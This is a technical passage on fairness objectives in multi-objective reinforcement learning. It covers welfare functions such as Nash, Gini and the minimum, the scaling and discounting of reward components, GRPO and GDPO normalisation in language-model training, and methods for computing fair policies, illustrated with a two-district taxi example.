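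A bound of 1/n can still allow a heavy loss for the person who would be better off if the minimum were maximized. Mandal and Gan construct a case in which the bound is tight. With two people, for example, one action could give (0.0001, 1) and the other (0.01, 0.01). Maximizing the minimum means always taking the second action. Maximizing the product means taking each action half the time, which gives a value vector of (0.00505, 0.505). Compared with maximizing the minimum, the first person loses about half and the second gets about fifty times as much. With ten people, the first person keeps only about a tenth of what maximizing the minimum would give them.

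### Objections and replies

A common worry about fairness objectives is that they can make everyone worse off for the sake of equality. In the first section's example, the Gini index ranks costs of (3, 3) as better than costs of (1, 2), and Hall and colleagues report the same failure for the Jain index, the Hoover index and the coefficient of variation. *Fair Influence Maximization* connects monotonicity to the *levelling-down objection*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in 1997.

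The objection applies to inequality indices but not to the Gini welfare function, despite its name. For two people and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, that function equals the average multiplied by one minus the Gini index. The index is 0.25 for (3, 1) and 0 for (1, 1), so an engineer who minimises it chooses (1, 1). The welfare function scores (3, 1) at 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and (1, 1) at 1. This function penalises inequality, but never enough to offset a gain that leaves nobody worse off. Inequality indices are still useful for describing a policy after the designer has chosen it.

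Another objection is that welfarism ignores rights and procedures. Suppose two dispatch policies both have the value vector (1.5, 1), but one chooses at random which passengers to turn away, and the other turns away people with foreign surnames. Any function of the value vector gives both policies the same score. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that people's acceptance of an allocation depends on how it came about as well as on who gets what.

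Kaplow and Shavell (2001) replied to objections of this kind with the theorem stated in their title, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. The idea is that if a method ranks the random policy strictly higher than the surname policy, it should still do so when the surname policy improves very slightly for everyone, say to (1.501, 1.001). The method then ranks the random policy higher even though it is worse for everyone.

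Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang objected that the result needs the strong assumptions of transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this misses their main point, since the critics concede that a particular society using a non-welfarist principle may still face the conflict.

For a decision process, the theorem proves less than it seems to, because the components of the taxi's reward count only rides, and residents also care about other things. Many would accept 0.001 fewer rides to live in a city whose taxis don't discriminate, so a policy that is better in every component need not be better for everyone. A designer can add a component for discrimination, but a policy that maximizes W may still discriminate if doing so provides enough extra rides. Removing the forbidden action from the model prevents this. *Economic Theories of Justice* (2019) similarly holds that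 welfare economics can accommodate many conceptions of justice, including libertarian ones, through the choice of W and of how to measure individual utility.

Choosing a welfare function from axioms still requires value judgements, because someone has to decide which axioms to adopt and then choose p or the Gini weights. Cousins and colleagues say that society, governments and the affected groups should decide what fairness means, not algorithm designers. They design a learning agent that must cope with a new welfare function at any step.

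*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) offers decision-makers a short list of policies instead of a single one. This *α-approximate portfolio* contains, for every p from −∞ to 1, a policy whose score is at least a fraction α of the best possible for that p. The algorithm starts with a very negative p, finds the best policy there, and searches for a higher p up to which that policy is still good enough. It then repeats this from the new p until it reaches 1. If all rewards are positive, the number of policies grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest reward. In a public-health example with α = 0.6, three policies were enough, and staff could compare their effects on people of different ages and levels of education.

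In the taxi example, the value vector (1.5, 1) has a minimum of 1, compared with a best possible 1.2, and an average of 1.25, compared with a best possible 1.5. Both are 83% of the best, and the fraction is higher for every p in between. An operator who cannot decide between the sum and the minimum could therefore choose the policy with this value vector and lose at most a sixth of the best score under either objective.

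Sometimes one policy is optimal under many welfare functions. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies systems with interchangeable participants, such as taxi fleets. It considers every welfare function that is monotone, concave and anonymous and that equals c at (c, …, c), a class that includes all the power means and Gini functions above. Under these functions, welfare never exceeds the average expected return. A policy that maximises this average and assigns the participants' roles at random gives everyone the same expected return, so its welfare equals the average and it is optimal under every function in the class.

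The taxi example becomes symmetric if each run is equally likely to start in A or B. Riding at every step then has the value vector (1.5, 1.5), which maximizes the sum, the geometric mean, the minimum and every Gini function.

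## Setting the scale, zero point and discount rate of each component

The taxi results so far count a ride in A the same as a ride in B and start both counts at zero. Either assumption could be wrong. A ride in B might save two hours of walking while a ride in A saves ten minutes, and the residents of A might already have a bus.

Suppose the taxi serves only A with probability p and only B otherwise, so that its value vector is (3p, 2 − 2p). The best p depends on the units and the zero points:

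| Change to the components | Sum | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Multiply B's rewards by 10 | 0 | 20/23, about 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Add 1 to A's total | 1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Add 1 to both totals | 1 | 0.4 | 7/12, about 0.58 |

When B's rewards are ten times as large, the sum is 3p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 17p, which is highest at p = 0. The minimum is highest where 3p = 20(1 − p), so p = 20/23. The change therefore shifts rides towards B under the sum, because each of B's rides is worth more, and towards A under the minimum, because B needs fewer rides to be as well off as before. The product of the two values changes from 6p(1 − p) to 60p(1 − p), which still peaks at p = 1/2.

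Adding 1 to A's total doesn't change which policy maximizes the sum, but it does change which policy maximizes the product. The product is now (3p + 1)(2 − 2p). Its slope is 4 − 12p, so it is largest at p = 1/3.

If the districts report their own benefits, these effects can give them a reason to misreport. B gains by exaggerating the value of a ride under the sum and by understating it under the minimum. Under Nash welfare, neither makes any difference.

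For the same reason, a designer cannot give B priority under Nash welfare by multiplying B's rewards. The designer has to use exponents instead, as in $v_1^{c_1}v_2^{c_2}$, and the best p is then c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If A has three times as many residents as B, exponents of 3 and 1 give p = 3/4. Hall and colleagues list other reasons for unequal exponents, such as ownership shares and access rights.

### Which comparisons each function needs

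A designer who doesn't know whether a ride in B is worth one unit or ten should want a ranking that comes out the same either way. Social choice theory turns this into a test: list the changes of unit and zero point that must not affect the ranking, then find the functions that pass. Hall and colleagues describe four cases, restated here for benefits instead of costs:

| What the designer can compare between people | Changes that must not matter | What remains |
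|---|---|---|
| Levels (who is worse off) | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's value | The minimum |
| Differences (who gains more) | Multiplying all values by the same positive number and adding a separate constant to each | A weighted sum |
| Levels and differences | Multiplying all values by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each | The average with an adjustment for inequality, such as a Gini function |
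| Nothing; only ratios between one person's own gains have meaning | Multiplying each value by its own positive number and adding its own constant | The product of gains over a benchmark |

These results also rely on the axioms from the previous section. In the first row, those axioms alone would permit a rule that depends only on the median person, or even only on the best-off. To single out the minimum, Hall and colleagues also require that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers welfare if it leaves their order unchanged.

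The last row needs a benchmark, which is a fixed outcome that is worse for everyone than the available ones, such as no service at all. The product then multiplies each person's gain over the benchmark. Without a benchmark, only dictatorial rules pass, meaning rules that rank outcomes by one person's values and ignore everyone else's. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is a similar result for rules that use only each person's ranking.

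Choosing the benchmark can be the main ethical decision. Suppose A gets one bus ride regardless of what the taxi does, so A's total is 3p + 1. If the benchmark is "no taxi", the bus ride cancels out and the best p is 1/2. If it is "no transport", the bus ride counts as part of A's gain and the best p falls to 1/3, which gives B more taxi service to compensate for having no bus.

None of the four rows covers power means other than the sum, the geometric mean and the minimum. These means require a common unit and a meaningful zero, so that it makes sense to say one person is twice as well off as another. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, adding 1 to both totals raises the taxi's best probability of serving A from 0.6 to about 0.77.

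A designer can work out which comparisons are justified by asking what they would need to know to make them. Hall and colleagues return to the households whose solar power a grid operator must cut. Each household's loss is the energy cut multiplied by θ, its loss per unit of energy. If all the households have identical panels and pay the same tariff, θ is the same for everyone, so differences are comparable and the sum is suitable. If θ varies and the operator cannot check it, Nash welfare is safer, with "no power accepted" as the benchmark. If the operator can tell only which household is worst affected, the minimum is the natural choice.

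People may misreport their θ when the answer affects how much they lose. Operators therefore often use measurable stand-ins that nobody can misreport, though these may differ from what people care about. Hall and colleagues recommend writing the chosen level of comparability into the specification along with the welfare function, so that others can challenge it.

### Normalising by the range

Designers often try to avoid choosing units by dividing each component by its range over the available options. Changing one plan can then break a tie between two others, as in the previous section's example from Hall and colleagues, because it changes how much one unit counts for each person.

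The taxi example has the same problem. Its ranges are 3 rides in A and 2 in B, so a ride counts 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B, and the normalised sum is 1 for every p. Adding a reckless plan that provides no rides and causes damage to A worth −3 doubles A's range to 6, even though nobody would choose that plan. A ride in A then counts 1/6, and the best policy is to serve only B.

The remedy is to fix the reference points in advance and justify them. Hall and colleagues accept violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives if the violations are deliberate and easy to interpret. Besides the Nash benchmark, they mention the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, which uses each person's best and worst values. In the taxi example, the worst value is 0 for both districts and the best values are 3 and 2, so this solution chooses p = 1/2, which gives each district the same fraction of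 its maximum.

When a learning agent estimates each component's range from its own experience, that estimate grows as the agent explores, so the exchange rate between components drifts during training.

### Different discount rates

The discount factor also affects the scale of a component's return. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 with γ = 0.9 and 2 with γ = 0.5. If components have different discount factors, no choice of units can fully compensate, because the relative weight of their rewards changes over time.

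Suppose an agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 2) at every step forever. The first component has a discount factor of 0.9 and the second 0.5. From the start of the run, the two choices are worth:

| Choice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | **0.81** | **0.73** |
| (0, 2) | **2** | **1** | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The best plan for the sum takes (0, 2) twice and then (1, 0) from the third step on, for a value of 2 + 1 + 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 11.1. An agent that restarts its discounting at every step always compares 1 with 2, as in the first column, so it never switches. It gets 4, less than the 10 it would get by always taking (1, 0).

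Rescaling the components changes when the best plan switches but does not prevent the switch. If the designer multiplies each component by its own 1 − γ, so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1 in both, the best plan switches at the fifth step.

Silviu Pitis gives a similar example in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Someone values work at 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9, and play at 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.20, the most of any plan. But the next day, playing for one more day before working is again the best plan, so the person ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00.

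Pitis proves that this is unavoidable if the combined reward is Markov. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values. Write V₁ and V₂ for the individual values, w₁ and w₂ for their weights, and V₁′ and V₂′ for the values at the next step. If the same weights apply at every step, we can expand the combined value in two ways:

$$w_1(R_1+\gamma_1V_1')+w_2(R_2+\gamma_2V_2')\;=\;R+\gamma\,(w_1V_1'+w_2V_2')$$

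The future values V₁′ and V₂′ can vary independently, so their coefficients must match on both sides. This gives w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. If both weights are non-zero, then γ₁ = γ₂.

Letting the weights change during the run solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of component i by γ_i/γ, where γ is the discount factor of the combined objective. In the example with γ = 0.9, the first weight stays at 1 and the second falls from 1 to 0.56 and then 0.31. At the third step the agent compares 1 with 2 × 0.31 = 0.62 and correctly switches. The state needs only one extra number for each component, instead of the whole history. The proof does not determine γ, and Pitis regards choosing it as an ethical question.

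Following the original plan has its own cost. In the example, the second beneficiary gets nothing after the second step, however long the process lasts, because the preferences held at step 1 settle everything that follows. That is hard to defend if later steps affect later generations. One alternative is to reset the weights every N steps. With N = 10, the second beneficiary gets the first two steps of every ten. Pitis prefers *historical discounting*, which mixes the inherited weight with the original one at every step:

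$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;\eta\,y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}+(1-\eta)\,w_i$$

With η = 0.9, the second weight in the example goes from 1 to 0.6 to 0.4 and settles at 0.2, so the agent still switches at the third step. With η below about 0.69, it never switches. If preferences change, the new ones gradually replace the old. Pitis illustrates this with a worker who comes to value an occasional day off. With η = 0.95, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan has a value of 3.163 under the original preferences, close to the maximum of 3.200.

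Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show that even beneficiaries with identical rewards can need a policy with memory. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Renovating it would cost each of them $1 million in one year and raise their earnings to $6 million a year after that. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their total discounted earnings, in millions, are:

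| Renovate | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 11.00 | 10.33 | 9.89 | 9.59 | 9.00 |
| Bob | 2.00 | 3.67 | 4.22 | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Sum | 13.00 | 14.00 | **14.11** | 14.00 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would, but the sum is highest if they wait for exactly two years. A policy that depends only on the state of the hotel cannot do this, because the state does not record how long they have waited. Such a policy can renovate with probability 1/4 each year, which gives a sum of about 13.67, more than either deterministic policy without memory.

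The optimal policy needs no memory beyond a step counter. To find it, Bahmani and colleagues first obtain the long-run policy by solving the problem for the most patient beneficiary alone, breaking ties in favour of the next most patient. They then calculate what each beneficiary would gain or lose if the agent departed from that policy at step t. These amounts shrink fastest for the least patient, so beyond some step no departure is worthwhile. The steps before that point form a finite problem that backward induction can solve.

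The method takes polynomial time unless two discount factors are nearly equal. In one case with factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249, the finite part is more than 120,000 steps long. Restricting the search to policies without memory doesn't help, because finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

In the long run, the most patient beneficiary decides and the others only break ties. Few people would accept this as fair. If the beneficiaries' discount factors are guesses, or a programmer chose them to make training more stable, it is safer to use one discount factor for all components. Pitis notes that an agreed common rate would remove the impossibility, although it would override what some people say they want.

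### Normalisation in language-model training

Developers of language models face the problem of scale whenever they add a format score to a correctness score. Many of them use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response j an *advantage*:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

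Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If there are several rewards, r_j is usually their weighted sum.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to adding the rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, and the first response earns (0, 0). If the second earns (1, 0), the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.707. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.707 and 0.707. If the second earns (1, 1), the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The advantages are still −0.707 and 0.707, although the second response has now met both goals instead of one.

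Their alternative, *group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation* (GDPO), normalises each reward first and then adds the results:

| Second response | Normalised first reward | Normalised second reward | GDPO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.707, 0.707 | 0, 0 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| (1, 1) | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 | −1.414, 1.414 | −0.707, 0.707 |

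GDPO then rescales the advantages across all the prompts in a batch, which keeps the ratio of two to one between these cases.

In five training runs on tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. On hard mathematics problems, a model trained with GDPO to keep its answers short solved 29.4%, compared with 23.1% for GRPO. Before this training, the model solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.

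Later papers have repeated the comparison while testing methods of their own. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models to write database queries and to follow instructions. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, used programming tasks, and Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, used tool calls. Their average scores, in per cent, are:

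| Task and model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3 billion (Zhai and colleagues) | 65.4 | **67.3** |
| Database queries, 7 billion | 70.9 | **71.6** |
| Instructions, 4 billion | 61.1 | **61.4** |
| Programming, 0.5 billion (Hu and colleagues) | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Programming, 1.5 billion | **35.6** | 35.4 |
| Programming, 3 billion | 43.3 | **43.4** |
| Programming, 7 billion | 47.3 | **48.9** |
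| Tool calls with two rewards, 1.5 billion (Olaleye and colleagues) | **47.9** | 47.4 |
| Tool calls with three rewards, 1.5 billion | 39.7 | **44.6** |

GDPO helps in some settings, but several of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance variation between runs.

The theoretical case for GDPO is also weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest, because in their example GDPO and GRPO both give advantages of zero when the rewards have equal weights. The example has three responses, in which the first reward is 1, 1 and 0 and the second is 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. They argue that GDPO would preserve the differences between responses, but it does so only within each reward. The normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the same with opposite signs for the second, so each response's values add up to zero.

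In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captions, with continuous scores for accuracy, coverage and style. They prove that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two reward vectors with the same total. But choosing a weighted sum as the objective already means treating vectors with equal totals as equally good. The stronger complaint is that GRPO can give (1, 0) and (1, 1) the same advantage even though their totals differ.

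One could fix that by not dividing by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages ±0.5 and ±1. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool-calling task, correctness in training improved as much as with GDPO, but the model never learned the format and got it right 0% of the time on the test.

### What the normalised objective is

Dividing by a standard deviation changes the objective, even with a single reward. Suppose a prompt has a reward of 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability q. In a large group the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so GRPO follows the gradient

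$$\frac{\nabla q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\nabla\bigl(2\arcsin\sqrt q\bigr).$$

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves this result. Raising the success rate by one percentage point counts about five times as much on a prompt where the model succeeds 1% or 99% of the time as on one where it succeeds half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that without the division, training maximises the average success rate.

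The effect depends on group size. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives the exact weight for a group of G responses. With two responses, the weight is the same for every q, and with four it varies only between 1.62 and 1.73. With sixteen, it ranges from about 1.9 at q = 0.5 to 3.9 at the extremes of q.

With several rewards, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total. Hu and colleagues point out that the variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so the reward with the largest scale can dominate. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the sum. Their method, CorrGRPO, replaces each covariance with a correlation, which has no units. In programming tests it scored between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO on average. CorrGRPO doesn't change the numerator of the advantage, so the designer's weights still determine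 how the responses in a group compare, and only the size of the group's update changes. However, multiplying every reward by ten makes CorrGRPO's advantages ten times as large, whereas GRPO's stay the same.

GDPO changes the weights themselves. Olaleye and colleagues show that if we treat the standard deviations as constants during each update, GDPO follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\,\mathbb E\bigl[r^{(k)}\mid x\bigr]\Bigr],$$

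where x is a prompt and σ_k(x) is the standard deviation of reward k among the responses to it. The less a reward varies on a prompt, the more each point of it counts there. If all four responses to a prompt have the right format and differ slightly in length, GDPO magnifies those small differences until they have the same spread as any other reward.

GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, so, as with range normalisation, irrelevant alternatives (here, the other responses in the group) can change which of two responses ranks higher. Suppose four responses earn (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the two rewards have equal weights. The first reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second 0.58. GDPO then gives (1, 0) an advantage of −0.37 and (0, 1) an advantage of −0.63. If the third response had earned (0, 1) instead, these two advantages would be swapped. GRPO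 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) equal advantages in both groups.

Nash welfare and GDPO are both unaffected by the units of each reward, but only Nash welfare gives priority to components with low values. Its logarithm weights a small gain in component i by 1/V_i. GDPO weights the gain by 1/σ_i, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is the same at a success rate of 1% as at 99%.

Zhai and colleagues keep GDPO's weights but assign each reward's advantage mainly to the words and symbols in the response that the reward depends on, such as a wrong column name in a database query. This change raised accuracy on database queries from 67.3% to 68.6% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for the larger one.

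### Easy, correlated and saturated rewards

Changing the weights often has less effect than a designer expects. Liu and colleagues trained a model to give correct answers within a length limit. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model reached nearly the maximum within 100 steps while correctness fell. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 made little difference under either algorithm. For GRPO, part of the reason is that it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in the length term, so the division cancels the weight.

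Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the hard mathematics problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Such conditions make the rewards correlated, because a wrong answer loses both at once. According to Olaleye and colleagues, this correlation changes the effect of the weights. If two normalised rewards have weights w₁ and w₂ and a correlation of ρ, the covariance of their weighted sum with the first reward is w₁ + ρw₂, and with the second it is w₂ + ρw₁. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, these are 1.4 and 1.3, so the combined signal follows the two rewards almost equally even though the second has half the weight of the first.

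Their method removes the correlation between rewards before it applies the weights. This can make the effective weight of the less important reward negative. For weights a > b, this happens when the correlation ρ is above 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment with those weights and a correlation of about 0.98, the effective weights were 2.94 and −2.01. The model learned to answer correctly in the wrong format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calls with three rewards, the method raised the training reward by 3.8% compared with GDPO, but accuracy on new prompts was no better (43.8% against 44.6%). Olaleye and colleagues advise merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing.

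They also point out that correlated rewards need no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards. When each component is a different beneficiary's reward, the weights should nearly always be read this way, because merging the rewards of people who gain and lose together, or removing what those rewards have in common, would undercount those people.

A different problem, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, is that under GDPO a reward close to its maximum keeps its full influence as long as it still varies within groups. They multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^κ, where s is the reward's average as a fraction of its possible range and κ (their γ) sets the strength. If format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.4, κ = 1 reduces the weight of format relative to correctness by a factor of 12.

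This can change whether a response is encouraged or discouraged. Suppose a response scores 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average on format and 1 below on correctness, and the two components originally have equal weights. GDPO encourages this response, but any κ above about 0.16 discourages it.

In mathematics tests with one training run per configuration, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. In a separate test with several runs, its accuracy averaged 49.9%, against 42.6% for GDPO, but its responses were longer, at 856 tokens (words or parts of words) against 487. The untrained model scored 47.8% with 2,212 tokens, so the method's main benefit over no training was shorter responses.

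Unlike GDPO's standard deviations, the factor (1 − s)^κ gives priority to the component that is doing worse. It is the slope of −(1 − s)^(κ+1)/(κ + 1), so if we ignore the other normalisation steps, training minimises a weighted sum of each component's shortfall from the maximum score, 1 − s, raised to the power κ + 1. The shortfalls are squared when κ = 1, and as κ grows the largest one dominates, much as it does when the welfare function is the minimum. The method is therefore close to maximising a concave welfare function of expected rewards, whose units and zero points the designer fixes in advance by stating each reward's lowest and highest possible values.

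Those limits matter as much as any other choice of scale. Wang and colleagues warn that training may not be able to raise a component to its stated maximum. If a third of the problems are too hard for the model, or have wrong answer keys, correctness will never get near 1, and it will keep a large weight even when the model has little left to learn.

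## Computing a policy that maximises the welfare of expected returns

The welfare of expected returns depends on a policy only through its value vector, which is a linear function of the occupancy measure. If W is concave, finding the best policy is therefore a convex optimisation problem. Standard software solves such problems reliably because every local optimum is a global optimum.

### The procedure

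Hall and colleagues describe the calculation for a process with a fixed number of steps:

1. Write the flow constraints for an unknown table of occupancies.
2. Find the table that satisfies them and gives the highest W.
3. Divide each entry by the total for its state and step, which gives the policy.

For the taxi, write $r^A_t$ and $m^A_t$ for the probabilities that it rides in A or moves out of A at step t, and similarly for B. It starts in A, so the constraints are

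$$r^A_1+m^A_1=1,\qquad r^B_1+m^B_1=0,$$
$$r^A_t+m^A_t=r^A_{t-1}+m^B_{t-1},\qquad r^B_t+m^B_t=r^B_{t-1}+m^A_{t-1}\qquad(t=2,3),$$

with no entry below zero. Under Nash welfare, the objective is the square root of $(r^A_1+r^A_2+r^A_3)(r^B_1+r^B_2+r^B_3)$. The solution is:

| Step | Ride in A | Move from A | Ride in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
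| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ride columns add up to 1.5 and 1. Dividing gives a policy that rides with probability 0.5 at step 1 and always rides after that, which is the fair coin toss from earlier sections.

An infinite-horizon discounted process needs only one entry for each state and action. Cousins and colleagues prove that a program can then find a policy within ε of the best welfare in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and beneficiaries, the largest reward, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and a constant λ. The constant is defined so that if no value changes by more than δ, the welfare W changes by at most λδ. The result builds on linear programs for single rewards, which Zahavy and colleagues extended in 2021 to other convex objectives.

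How the designer writes W affects how easy the problem is to solve. Maximising the minimum becomes a linear program if the designer adds a variable z, requires every beneficiary's value to be at least z, and maximises z. Nash welfare can be written as a product, a geometric mean or a sum of logarithms. All three have the same best policy, but only the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms are concave.

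Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, write the Gini function as the lowest of the weighted sums that result from assigning its weights to people in every possible order. Using one constraint per order works for three people, but twelve people have 479 million orders. A shorter formulation uses the sum of the k lowest values, which is

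$$L_k=\max_r\Bigl[k\,r-\sum_i\max(0,\,r-v_i)\Bigr].$$

The Gini function equals $\sum_k(w_k-w_{k+1})L_k$, with $w_{n+1}=0$. For values (3, 1) and weights 0.75 and 0.25, this gives the correct result, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5. For twelve people, the linear program needs only 156 extra variables.

The running-time result doesn't directly cover Nash welfare, because the geometric mean's slope is unbounded near zero and so it has no finite λ. A designer can avoid this problem by adding the constraint that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the most they could get. This keeps the search away from zero and excludes no optimal policy, because the Nash policy always meets the constraint, as the section on welfare functions showed. For the taxi, the constraints v₁ ≥ 1.5 and v₂ ≥ 1 leave only the point (1.5, 1).

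If W is not concave, as with the S-shaped curves for toxic doses, the flow constraints still hold, but a solver may return a policy that is only locally optimal.

### Using algorithms for a single reward

Many existing programs can handle only one reward. *Policy iteration*, the usual method of improving a policy, computes the current policy's values, chooses the best next action assuming those values describe the future, and repeats. Cousins and colleagues show how this fails when the welfare function W is the minimum, using an example with two actions that give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever.

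Suppose γ = 0.9 and the current policy always takes action 1, so its value vector is (10, 0). If the agent takes action 1 with probability p on the next step and then continues as before, the values are 9 + p and 1 − p. The minimum is highest at p = 0, so the agent switches entirely to action 2. For the same reason, it then switches back to action 1, and it never finds the best policy, which takes each action half the time and has the value vector (5, 5).

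The method mistakenly treats future values as fixed when the update will change them. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, each update turns a deviation of d from one half into a deviation of −dγ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.4, the deviation shrinks by a third each time and the method converges. With γ of 0.5 or more, the deviation doesn't shrink.

If W is smooth and concave, the designer can use the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimisation. Each step weights the reward components by the slopes of W at the current value vector, then uses an ordinary algorithm to find the best policy for the weighted sum. The designer moves only part of the way towards this new policy by averaging its occupancy measure with that of the old one.

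Suppose the taxi currently chooses (3, 0) with probability 0.8 and (0, 2) otherwise, which gives (2.4, 0.4), and W is the sum of logarithms. The weights are 1/2.4 ≈ 0.42 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the best plan for the weighted sum is (0, 2). Switching to it entirely would leave A with nothing, but moving three-eighths of the way towards it gives (1.5, 1).

At (1.5, 1) the weights are 2/3 and 1. The current policy and the plans (3, 0) and (0, 2) all score 2, while (1, 1) scores 1.67. Since no plan scores higher than the current policy and W is concave, the policy is optimal. The same test can check any proposed policy with one run of a single-reward algorithm.

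### The policy depends on the start

Siddique and colleagues prove that, in an infinite-horizon process, at least one optimal policy is stationary for every welfare function that never decreases when a component increases. This policy may have to randomise its actions.

Which stationary policy is best can depend on where the run begins. In an example from Cousins and colleagues, the main state again has two actions that pay (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever, but some runs begin in an entry state that first pays one beneficiary a bonus. With a bonus of 1, γ = 0.9 and the minimum as W, the best stationary policies are:

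| Start | Probability of action 1 in the main state | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Main state | 1/2 | (5, 5) |
| Entry state that pays (1, 0) | 4/9 | (5, 5) |
| Entry state that pays (0, 1) | 5/9 | (5, 5) |

In the second row, the values are 1 + 9p and 9(1 − p), which are equal at p = 4/9. If the agent used p = 1/2, the value vector would be (5.5, 4.5). So the agent has to remember where the run began. If it replans in the main state as though the run had just started, it never makes up for the bonus. With a bonus of 9 or more, its best policy is always to serve the other beneficiary.

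Because the policy never stops compensating for the first step, it eventually overcompensates. After that step, the second beneficiary gains 1/9 more per step on average than the first, so their expected undiscounted totals are equal after nine more steps. The policy still favours the second beneficiary after that, and by step 100 the expected totals are 45 and 55. The discounted returns barely reflect this gap because discounting gives the later steps almost no weight.

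A policy that also uses the step number can compensate sooner. If it gives the second step to the second beneficiary and then takes action 1 with probability 0.494, its value vector is still (5, 5), but the totals stay much closer together. Any function of the value vector gives both policies the same score, so a designer who wants prompt compensation has to specify it separately.

Averaging over entry states can hide the unfairness completely. If half of all runs begin in each entry state, using p = 1/2 everywhere gives expected values of (5, 5), even though in every run the beneficiary without the bonus has an expected return of only 4.5. A designer who cares about fairness from each entry state should solve the problem separately for each one.

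Siddique and colleagues show that one policy is optimal from every start if the components measure average reward per step over an unlimited run and the agent can travel between all the states it doesn't leave for good. In the example, that policy takes each action half the time. It works from every start because a single bonus adds nothing to a long-run average, so the policy doesn't need to compensate for it.

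### Learning when the process is unknown

So far the designer has known the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them must try actions whose results it doesn't know, and letting the beneficiaries take turns directing this exploration may not work. Cousins and colleagues add a third action, with rewards (2/3, 2/3), to the two with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives each beneficiary an expected return of 6.67, while the best mixture of the other two gives each 5. But neither beneficiary would choose it, since each has an action that gives them a reward of 1. An agent that explored for one beneficiary at a time would probably try the third action too rarely to learn its value.

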